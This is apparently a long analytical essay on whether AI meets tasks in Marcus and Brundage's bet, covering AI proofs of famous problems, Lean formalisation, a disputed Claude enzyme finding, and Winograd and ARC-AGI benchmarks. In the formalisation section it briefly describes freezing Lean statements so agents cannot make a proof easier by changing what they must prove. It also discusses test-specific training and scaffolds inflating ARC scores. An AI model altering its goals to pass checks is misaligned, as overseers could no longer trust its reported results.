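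That proof may also have cost more than the bet allows. The model worked for 88 hours with 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If all the agents ran the whole time, the bet's $1 million would cover their 880,000 hours only at $1.14 an hour or less. The agents that built Carlini's compiler cost about $3.70 an hour on the same assumption. At that price the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost over $3 million, though prices may well fall enough before the end of 2027 to bring such a proof within the bet's $1 million.

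### Is a proof a scientific discovery?

A theorem could count as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery even though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. As with the Pulitzer, "calibre" refers to quality rather than eligibility. A proof can also win a Nobel in another field. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for a proof, published in 1965, that black holes follow from general relativity under very broad conditions.

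On that reading, the Riemann hypothesis is about as strong a candidate as possible. Marcus meant the prize-level tasks to test whether AI could surpass any single person, and no one had proved the hypothesis in over 160 years of work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calling it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

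"Paradigm-shifting" is a more difficult condition, because the discovery must change what researchers believe or how they work. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof did not change their view of the primes. It did make the thousands of published results that assume the hypothesis more secure.

The Yang–Mills existence proof illustrates the same difference. David Gross, who chairs the committee that reviewed it, shared the 2004 physics prize for showing that the strong force gets weaker at very short distances, which gave physicists new predictions to test. The proof puts the theory on a sound mathematical footing, but experimenters don't need to change their work because of it.

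A paradigm also has to be something other people can use. According to Maier, on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. A prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Cutts (2026) says in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles. If AI is only the telescope, the discovery arguably belongs to whoever works out what it has found.

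I don't think a lack of explanation settles the matter, though. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller won the 1987 Nobel Prize in Physics for finding ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, although nobody could explain why they did. Understanding of the Riemann proof is also improving quickly. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol have already built on the Navier–Stokes result by proving a limit on how far its construction can be improved.

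I worry more about how well these results predict discoveries outside mathematics. A system that works in Lean can try thousands of ideas and find out almost at once which proofs are valid. Yudkowsky expected the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". But in much of science, an experiment may take months and its result may have several explanations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that AI could find a new law of physics or the cause of a disease.

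### An enzyme system and a dispute about who found it

The best-known recent example from biology is much less impressive. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew what the new system did as of early October.

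Finding an enzyme system with an unknown function seems closer to the first observation of CRISPR than to the work that won a Nobel Prize. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's odd repeated sequences in 1987, but the 2020 chemistry prize went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for turning the system into a tool.

The finding may not have been new, either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery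 on its own?* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily resolve this dispute. Anyone can run the Riemann proof through a checker, but no program can establish whether a biological finding was new or who had the idea. The dispute shows that published papers wouldn't be enough to judge task 9. The judges would need the full record of what people told the system and what data it had.

### Could AI have discovered general relativity?

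DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that avoids part of this problem. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory would be new to the system, but we would already know the right answer. The Free Press Journal describes the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

The date is well chosen. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so the system could check a new theory against that discrepancy. No one had yet found the equations that relate the curvature of space and time to the matter in it.

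A judge could ask the system how much the Sun bends passing starlight. Einstein calculated this in 1911 and got about half the value that general relativity gives. A system that repeated the best physics available then would therefore give the wrong answer, while one that had discovered general relativity would give about twice that value.

A few researchers have trained models on old texts. Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a small model trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens. One version uses texts only up to 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie (2026), on English texts published before 1931. Given some examples in its prompt, talkie could write a few very simple programs in Python, which dates from 1991. This shows some ability to use an unfamiliar idea, but falls far short of discovering general relativity.

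These experiments also reveal two problems with the test. First, old texts are hard to date. A scan of a book from 1900 may include a modern introduction, and talkie's developers reported that some later knowledge had leaked in. Second, Ranke-4B was trained on far less text than frontier models, which train on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many. If a model trained on texts available in 1911 failed, we wouldn't know whether it lacked originality or had too little training data to be good at physics.

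The questioner can also reveal the answer. Asking a system to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time supplies the main idea. A better test would give it the anomalies known in 1911, along with several that turned out not to matter, and let it decide which ones need a new theory.

### What it means to formalise a proof

A proof in a paper is an argument addressed to other mathematicians, so it leaves out steps that they can fill in. A formal proof includes enough detail for a program to check every step. Here is a simple one. If two numbers are even, they equal $2k$ and $2m$ for some whole numbers $k$ and $m$. Their sum is then $2(k+m)$, which is even too. In Lean this becomes:

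```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `ha` is the assumption that *a* is twice some whole number. The two `obtain` lines name the whole numbers *k* and *m*. The last line gives *k* + *m* as the number we need, and the `omega` tool does the remaining arithmetic. If we had given *k* − *m* instead, Lean would have rejected the proof.

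Lean can't check whether the theorem we stated is the one we meant. If we forget the "2 *" in the third line, the theorem becomes the trivial claim that *a* + *b* equals some whole number, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Something like this happened on a much larger scale with Yang–Mills. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

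The tenth task requires some comprehension, even though a program checks the result. A system has to supply the steps that the author left out and express the author's definitions correctly. It can find the missing steps partly by trial and error, because Lean reports every failure, but a wrong definition produces no error message.

### Twenty papers out of twenty

The test agreed after Daniel Litt's objection requires success on 20 out of 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics and resting on existing formal libraries. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only about a 36% chance of passing if it gets one attempt at each. If it can try again whenever Lean rejects its proof, and the attempts are independent, two attempts raise its success rate to 99.75% per paper and its chance of passing to about 95%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some papers will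 be hard every time. Trying again doesn't help with misstated theorems, because those mistakes go undetected. If the system misstates 1% of theorems, it has only an 82% chance of getting through all 20 papers without such a mistake.

The limit to existing libraries narrowed the task substantially in 2024. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that formalising a single serious theorem then took several years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and planned only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. But AI has since formalised so much more mathematics that far more papers should now qualify.

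### Formalising proofs that people wrote

Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a goal Buzzard had been working towards. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It followed a human exposition from 1995, while Buzzard had been following a more modern proof, as he explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could complete the same formalisation in 30 hours.

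Even larger projects followed. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It also formalised the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge textbook of algebraic geometry. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work. They had been much less happy with Meta's error-filled attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks.

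The evidence closest to the bet's test comes from the mathematician Scott Armstrong, who formalises ordinary research papers. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists seven projects that he and his collaborators completed in two or three weeks with commercially available models. The table compares some of them with Fermat's Last Theorem and the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a human-led formalisation. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) provides the dates for the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

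| Proof | Who did most of the work | Time | Lines of Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020–2022 | People | 19 months | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days | 13 million |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | Claude and GPT models | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on diffusion | Claude and GPT models | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
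| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol's paper on fluid flow | Claude and GPT models | 1–2 days | 87,000 |

In Armstrong's method, one agent acts as a manager and maps which statements in the proof depend on which. The agents write the most important statements in Lean and freeze them, so that no agent can later make its job easier by changing what it has to prove. Up to a dozen cheaper agents then write the proofs. Armstrong estimates that the cheapest gets about 80% right, and stronger models repair the rest.

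Seven successes in three weeks is remarkable, but they don't quite match the test in the bet. The papers that Armstrong names all come from his own area of mathematics, where he can spot a wrong definition, and several are his own. He also chose them, whereas an opponent might choose a paper on knots that makes much of its argument in pictures.

AI systems have also formalised many proofs that they found themselves, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine, about a third of the hundreds of results in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* came with formal proofs. Such proofs count for much less towards the tenth task. A system writing its own proof can choose the easiest route in Lean, while a system given a paper has to follow someone else's reasoning. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also already in Mathlib, where experts had checked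 it, whereas most research papers have their own definitions.

The distinction is less clear when a published proof has a mistake. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 papers on finite simple groups. If one of the bet's 20 papers has a gap, the system has to repair it, and the judges must decide how much it can change and still be converting the proof. Correcting a wrong sign should be fine. Ignoring the paper and proving the theorem another way would not complete the task, even though it is harder in some respects.

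### How a judge could rule today

To test formalisation, the judges could pick 20 papers at random from the past few months, one from each of 20 areas, and discard any whose references go too far beyond the libraries. The system would get only the papers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' checks of the Riemann proof are a good model. The communities confirmed that the statement was right, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. For the bet, a specialist in each area would have to confirm that the statement is right, and should also compare the structure of the formal proof with the paper's.

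The budget of $50,000 of computing per paper would be generous, since Armstrong recommends only two $200 subscriptions and a server. The ten weeks of human work come to two and a half days per paper, although the judges shouldn't let anyone spend that time correcting the system's definitions. Nobody has published a trial with 20 papers chosen by someone else, and I wouldn't award the point until someone does. But I expect the best current systems to pass, perhaps after a failed first attempt at an awkward paper, and this looks like the most likely of Brundage's ten tasks to be passed.

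The ninth task depends much more on how the judges read it. If they want a discovery about the natural world, AI hasn't made one that meets the required standard, and the enzyme system falls far short. If they count mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis is important enough, but Alpöge's guidance is a serious obstacle. The local smoothing proof may be a better candidate if OpenAI's records show that people did little more than set the problem. The judges would still have to decide whether it shifted a paradigm, which is hard to know within two months of its release.

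I would not award the point on the present record, mainly because "paradigm-shifting" has to mean more than "very difficult". My judgment could change before the end of 2027. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, prediction markets gave a better than even chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028, although he considered that an overreaction. Mathematicians may also find methods in the new proofs that they can use elsewhere.

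Marcus and Brundage should ask their judges to decide soon whether a mathematical result counts as a major discovery. If it does, Brundage could win with formalisation, one great theorem and the six easier tasks, without AI having to write a great novel or screenplay. If the judges wait until 2028 to decide, they will know which man their answer would make the winner.

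## Puzzles designed to defeat pattern matching: Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI

Judging the bet's tasks takes experts, money and sometimes months of reading. Other researchers have looked for small questions that a computer can mark instantly but an AI can't answer from memory or from statistics about words. AI has now beaten the two best-known attempts: the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, and ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

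### One changed word

Levesque's test is about pronouns. He took the idea from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis:

> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence.

With "feared", "they" means the councilmen. With "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same either way, so readers must be using something they know about protests and the people who grant permits. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema. One of his own became the standard example:

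> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [small/large].

Anyone who has packed a bag knows that a trophy might not fit in a suitcase because the trophy is too large or the suitcase is too small. It seemed reasonable to expect a machine would need the same common sense.

The rules tried to exclude easier questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. The rules disallow this pair because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could answer by counting how often words occur together. Both sentences in a pair must also sound so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

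A machine sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any trick that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences and is wrong for one of them, so a machine that relies on it scores 50% on average, the same as random guessing.

Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, at three an hour, and the standard collection never grew beyond 285 sentences.

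### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. In a qualifying round, six systems answered 60 pronoun questions that the organisers had collected from published texts, so the contest didn't test true Winograd schemas. The best system got 58% right. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and did no better than chance on new ones.

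Language models changed this within three years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. A system by Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's system reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

Some of the sentences could still be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. "Repaired" suggests the roof, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Other researchers found 37 sentences like this among the 273 that most studies use. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so simple word associations can't explain a score of 90%.

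Elazar and colleagues, whose 2021 study Kocijan and colleagues quote, blamed models' high scores on lax scoring, leakage from large training sets, and flaws in the sentences. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. A system that gets 90.1% of single sentences right could be wrong on one sentence in nearly 20% of the pairs. If it had to get both sentences right, as models do in the NoCha test of novels, its score could be as low as about 80%.

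### WinoGrande

The team that reached 90.1% had also built WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of about 44,000 problems. They paid online workers to write the sentences, gave each worker a random topic to discourage repetition, and used software to filter out problems that a model could answer from superficial patterns. Their best model scored 79.1% on it at first, while people scored 94%.

With 44,000 problems, WinoGrande is big enough to train on, and the model that scored 90.1% on Levesque's easier schemas had been trained on it first. Models later approached human scores on WinoGrande too. Kocijan and colleagues object that its sentences often break Levesque's rules. This is unsurprising if Davis could write only three good schemas an hour.

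### Did the models have common sense?

Marcus and Davis, who had supported the challenge, were among the co-authors of the 2022 history, which explains why passing the challenge didn't mean what they had hoped. They and their colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas isn't a substitute for common-sense reasoning. They thought their main mistake was assuming that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to as well.

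They illustrated this with the trophy example. Someone who understands that a large object won't fit into a small container can use that fact to pack a van, pour milk into a bottle, or even cut an article to a word limit. A model trained to interpret pronouns might be able to use it only for pronouns.

Critics often raise such doubts about an AI test only after a machine has passed it, but some people raised this one in advance. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but lead to no progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would probably solve it, and Kocijan later came close.

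The argument shows that a high score on pronouns isn't enough to demonstrate common sense, but it doesn't show that models lack it. For that claim, Kocijan and colleagues relied on other failures, such as nonsensical answers from language models and garbled speech transcription. Those failures came from systems from 2022 or earlier, some of which were entirely different kinds of software. Making the same claim about a model from late 2026 requires new examples.

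Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that systems should also explain their answers. The organisers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. In 2022 they recommended bigger tasks with less tidy scoring, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken instructions. The novel and video-game tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage are similar, and they have the marking problems that Levesque wanted to avoid.

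### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet kept the automatic marking but changed what the test was supposed to measure. He argued in 2019 that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy as much skill as they like with enough training data or programming. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his definition is

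$$\text{intelligence}\ \propto\ \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

The top of the fraction is larger when the system can handle situations unlike those it has practised, and the bottom is larger when it started with more built-in knowledge or needed more practice. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

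ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs Chollet's tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than requiring only that a system be as flexible as a person, because such a system might need a thousand times as much practice to learn the same skills.

Nobody can calculate the fraction for a real language model, because researchers have no agreed way to measure its prior knowledge. To get around this, Chollet designed puzzles for which most knowledge is useless. They contain no words or facts about the world, and the solver needs only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must learn from only a few examples.

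### Solving a small puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in the same format. Zero is the background and every other digit stands for a colour.

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test

2 2 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 6 0
2 2 0 3        1 0 4 4        8 0 6 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 4        8 0 6 0

becomes        becomes        becomes

3 3 0 0        0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0        0 0 1 1           ?
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 1
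```

Several rules fit the first example. Perhaps 2s turn into 3s. Perhaps the shape on the left takes the colour of the shape on the right, which then disappears. Or perhaps the bigger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which then disappears.

The second example has no 2s, and the shape that remains is on the right, so only the size rule still works. In the test, the column of three 6s is bigger than the column of two 8s. The answer is a column of three 8s where the 6s were, with nothing else in the grid.

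The smaller shape was a single cell in both examples, but it has two cells in the test. A solver who had learned to look for a single cell would fail, because the rule depends on which shape is smaller. Real ARC puzzles work like this on larger grids and often combine several rules.

### Three versions in seven years

Language models scored poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the 100 test puzzles were hidden.

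ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules harder. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. The winner of the 2025 contest for small, cheap systems scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of simple games. On each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares how many actions an AI needs on each level with how many people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

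The table gives some of the main results on hidden puzzles and games. The figures for 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | – | about 3% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
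| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten models on the full list have exactly 98.5% on the first version. They are probably all missing the same one or two puzzles.

Scores rose fastest on the third version. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, called them the only test of general agentic intelligence that models had not saturated as of March, but a model saturated them less than six months later.

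Good scores on the still puzzles don't guarantee good scores on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on the first version, and scored 81.7% and 83.9% on the second. On the third, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Some of that gap may come from the software around the models, but probably not all of it. The still puzzles evidently did not test one or more abilities that the games require.

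### Which people does 100% describe?

The average human tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but charts of AI progress usually put human performance at 100%. Both figures are correct, because the 100% is the score of the testers as a group. Together they solved every puzzle in the test, since ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two testers had solved.

A group can score very highly even when its members don't. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

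$$1-0.4^9-9\times0.6\times0.4^8\approx 0.996$$

The 100% figure shows that the puzzles are fair, because ordinary people can solve each one, but it is a misleading standard for a single AI model. Scoring models the same way would mean giving each puzzle to a dozen models and counting it as solved if any two got it right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 72% in 2026, at $2.74 per puzzle. That is well above the average tester's score, but a chart with people at 100% would show the model far below them.

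The evidence for the first version is weaker than it looks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 people made over 1,700 attempts at 400 puzzles. That is about four attempts per puzzle, which is enough to estimate the overall average but not the difficulty of any one puzzle.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the baseline is somewhat better than a typical tester's play. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, run with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

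Once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had thought that AI might complete games but would need far more trial and error than people.

Measured by actions within a game, Astra learns more efficiently than people. But the denominator of Chollet's fraction also includes the knowledge and experience a player brings to the game, which action counts leave out. As in the Pokémon runs, the model started with far more training than any person. ARC Prize designed the games to make most of what it learned in training useless, but knowing how to write a search program or keep careful notes helps in almost any game.

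### Training on similar puzzles

Developers can prepare their systems specifically for ARC, and they can easily turn each public puzzle into many more. Rotating and reflecting a grid gives eight versions, and there are 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colours, so one puzzle can produce almost three million variants. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that many ARC systems rely on heavy augmentation of this kind or on knowledge their designers built in by hand.

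By late 2025 there were signs that general-purpose models had also been trained on ARC-like puzzles. Some, given only grids of digits, referred to the digits by the colours ARC uses, though the prompt didn't mention colours. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even carefully built sets of static puzzles become vulnerable as developers create training data aimed at them, and gives this as a reason for switching to games.

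Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, on ARC puzzles alone. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles, almost nine times GPT-4o's score on the hidden ones. It can't hold a conversation or write code, and nobody would call it more intelligent than GPT-4o in the ordinary sense. Practice on ARC puzzles can therefore produce a score of 44% without general intelligence.

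By Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, though, the small network did rather well, since it learned from about a thousand puzzles while GPT-4o was trained on much of the web. This result is evidence against treating the score as a measure of general ability, but not against his idea that efficient learning matters. The network scored only 7% on the second version, so the harder rules did make this approach less effective.

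ARC Prize responds to the charge of memorisation by keeping test material hidden, and ARC Prize (2026) claims that its games can't be memorised for this reason. That is true of particular games that have never leaked. But when a hidden test uses a familiar type of puzzle, practice on that type can still raise scores, as WinoGrande showed with pronouns.

### Searching for a rule

A program can also solve grid puzzles by trying rules until one works. Suppose it has 100 basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "remove the smallest shape". There are a million ways to combine three of them in order. A computer can run all of these on the examples, keep any that give the right outputs, and apply one to the test grid. This takes a good list of operations but no insight. There are a trillion combinations of six operations, so trying every rule soon requires a lot of computation. A language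 model can help by guessing which combinations are worth trying.

To discourage this, ARC Prize limits contest entries to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The systems also run without internet access. o3's results in 2024 illustrate why the spending limit matters, since using 172 times as much computing raised its score by only 12 points.

The limits now make little difference to whether AI can solve the second version. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four contest teams had scored over 85%, the mark for the Grand Prize, on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier. Contestants in the two puzzle competitions submitted 98,208 entries, about twelve per team. That gave them many chances to improve their public leaderboard scores by luck, which the private puzzles guard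 against.

The winning methods may still be specialised. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an impressively engineered entry, built for the second and third versions of the test, that scored 87.22% and 75.56% respectively on the public leaderboards. It used a freely available language model, compressed to fit on limited hardware. For the static puzzles, separate agents wrote and tested programs, and another agent checked their solutions. For the games, agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits the combination of many choices rather than a single breakthrough.

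### Scaffolds that do some of the thinking

On ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can matter more than the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a score of about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored about 1.5% on the hidden games with ARC Prize's ordinary setup.

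Before the model plans its next moves, their scaffold makes it decide which patterns in the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, and check that program against everything that has happened so far. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

Part of the improvement came from easier games. ARC Prize explains in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* that it deliberately made its public games easier than its hidden ones. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. But on the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.33% with the ordinary setup and 95.35% with their scaffold, so most of the gain came from the scaffold.

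Whether this is gaming the test depends on what we want to know. The scaffold's designers supplied the idea of forming and testing hypotheses, which is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test. That is too much help if we want to know what the model can do on its own initiative, but it is legitimate if we want to know whether the whole system can learn an unfamiliar game, as long as the scaffold works on games its designers never saw. Contest entries meet that condition to some extent, since Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

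Ordinary software settings can have a large effect as well. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup held its model back. On one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. The Decoder reported that the two settings raised Sol's score to 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison was probably unfair to Opus, because its score was on the hidden games and Sol's was probably on the easier public ones. OpenAI's "tripled" fits a rise from 13.33%, Sol's score on the public games.

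Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI made them available to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple software and has to decide what to write in its notes. In the other, a model can use the memory features its developer provides.

| Model | Standard setup | Best reported setup |
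| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of setup changes which model comes first. ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that a future AGI should manage with only its own notes. That requirement seems reasonable, but it makes the score partly a measure of note-taking. In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its memory features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", far better than it did with the standard setup at maximum effort.

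Cost limits are looser for these models than for contest entries. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that people cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time, and the energy their brains used would cost a fraction of a cent as electricity.

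### Moving the goalposts

Each time AI has beaten a version of ARC, ARC Prize has released a harder one. A fourth version is due in early 2027. To sceptics, this looks like the cycle Scott Alexander complained about, in which AI meets a standard and its critics choose another. Others make the opposite complaint, that the victories are hollow. In the headline of *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), The Decoder blamed the second version's decline on AI companies' habit of optimising for tests.

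Chollet has a good answer to the first complaint. When o3 beat the first version, he said that passing ARC-AGI doesn't amount to achieving AGI. In his view, we will know that AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to find tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and if the attempt fails, he should conclude that the gap has closed. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it held this position before September.

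The weakness of this position is that nobody can show that no such tasks exist, since someone else might think of one even if ARC Prize can't. But the search has become more informative as it has become harder. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years before o3's result. Scores on the second rose from 3% to almost 90% in fourteen months, and scores on the third rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six. If designers who set out to find AI's weaknesses can no longer find one that lasts a year, that is evidence of generality, even though each test was narrow.

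The fourth version could be a more serious case of moving the goalposts. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* described every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Most people can work out the rules of a simple game, but few ever have an important new idea. ARC Prize will be applying the same standard as before if ordinary testers can solve the invention tasks. If only exceptional people can solve them, the test will be closer to the bet's Nobel task than to a comparison between AI and a typical person.

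### Are grid puzzles too narrow?

ARC Prize accepts that the games are limited. Their rules never change at random, their goals are fixed, and they are far simpler than most situations people face. Nobody in them lies, makes vague requests or changes their mind. A system can score 100% and still be unable to cope with a real-time commercial action game.

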